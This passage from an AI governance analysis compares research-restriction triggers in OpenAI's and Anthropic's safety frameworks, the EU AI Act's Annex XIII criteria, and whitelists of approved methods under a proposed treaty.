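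OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It did not define either term. OpenAI also used a maximum rule across categories of risk, such as cybersecurity and persuasion. Its commitments applied when the risk in any one category rose, because abilities in different areas do not necessarily improve at the same rate. That possibility is also the best argument for a maximum rule in research, but a false alarm under OpenAI's framework led to extra safety work, while one under a research restriction could lead to prosecution.

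These company triggers capture the combined effect of many small improvements better than any of the five designs, because they compare whole models. Under a gain threshold of 3 for each technique, a developer could legally combine five techniques with gains of 2.5 each. If the gains multiplied, the total would be about 98, close to the 100-fold gap between the November agreement's monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP and its ban at 10^24. Combined gains are usually smaller than the product, but a research rule would still need a limit on the complete recipe as well as on each technique.

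### What replaced the triggers

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Under the July version, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this condition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent third party must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

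The policy's threshold for automated AI research still uses a related idea. Part of that threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At twice that rate, the effective scaleup would be about 81-fold in a year. The calculation describes the speed of the whole field and does not classify individual techniques.

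OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate High and Critical thresholds, defined in words, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For example, AI self-improvement can reach the Critical level if a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI measures capabilities in all three areas during each deployment the framework covers.

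OpenAI notes in the same document that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before, which allows more frequent releases. It uses this to argue for tests it can run more often. These advances are also a reason to doubt any trigger based mainly on pre-training.

Anthropic says the main reason for its new approach was a collective-action problem, in which less careful developers could set the pace if careful ones paused alone. Its move away from a fourfold trigger therefore doesn't prove that effective compute failed. But Anthropic did find effective compute hard to measure, even with full access to its own models, and a treaty body would have to apply it to techniques from rival states.

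Relying on judgement is also difficult, as Anthropic had already found. Two weeks before its new policy took effect, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines compute with other evidence without converting them to one unit. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

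The annex lists seven kinds of evidence:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities
- its reach among business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Annex XIII names no particular benchmark and sets no pass mark or weights. The Commission can therefore respond to a model that is unusually capable for its compute, but a developer with a borderline model cannot calculate whether it will be designated. That uncertainty is easier to accept in the AI Act, where designation brings duties such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks, than in a rule where a violation could lead to prison.

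The Act also counts compute more broadly than most estimates do. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Act's total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release as well as pre-training. This total still doesn't measure how much the compute improved the model. Minerva's extra training would add only about 10 per cent to the total, but on two benchmarks it had the same effect as using at least 67 times the original compute.

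### Listing approved methods instead

Perhaps no metric or combination of metrics is good enough to decide whether research is legal. The results for Minerva and for reasoning training strongly support this view. On this view, the rule should list approved methods or restricted categories of research, and measured gain should serve only as evidence.

The November agreement already does some of this. Its approach to restricted research includes a whitelist of permitted activities, which the coalition would update over time. Monitored training runs may use only approved methods. A treaty could also ban whole categories of research, such as work on new optimisers, architectures or reinforcement-learning algorithms for general-purpose models.

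The best argument for a list is that it applies before the first experiment. Nobody can measure a technique's gain until someone has invented it, written the code and trained a model with it, and by then the research that the rule was meant to prevent has already happened. A gain threshold can still stop people from publishing the technique, developing it further or using it in larger runs.

A list also gives honest researchers more certainty. Someone who uses an approved method needs no baseline curve or secret test, and does not have to worry about a metric changing halfway through a project. Steering would also be harder, because an unapproved method would remain illegal even if it left loss unchanged. Inspectors could still treat a large, unexplained gain as a reason to investigate, which is how Scher proposes to use capability measurements.

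How much research the rule restricts depends on how it treats methods that are not on the list. If everything unlisted is illegal, a new optimiser needs approval whether it saves 1 per cent of compute or 75 per cent, and so does any harmless technique invented later. Such a rule would be much broader than the restrictions Scher and colleagues describe, which they say narrowly target work that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine the agreement.

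Approving methods one at a time could also be slow. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning needed for post-training methods typically uses less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Many people therefore have enough compute to develop them, and a technical body might receive far more applications than it could examine.

If the rule leaves unlisted methods undecided, the whitelist works as a safe harbour, and researchers who use those methods still have to argue about what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean. Restricted categories are also ambiguous. "Data curation" covers both removing duplicate web pages and assembling the text that made Minerva so much better at mathematics. An approved category such as "fine-tuning on cleaned text" could be stretched to include worked solutions written by a stronger model, which might pass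 on much of that model's reasoning ability.

The technical body would also need some basis for adding a method to the list. If it relied on measured gains, it would again have to choose metrics and decide how to combine them. If it relied on expert judgement alone, neither a refused applicant nor a rival government that suspected favouritism could check the decision. The parties would then lose the main advantage of a number, which is that people who distrust one another can calculate it separately and compare results.
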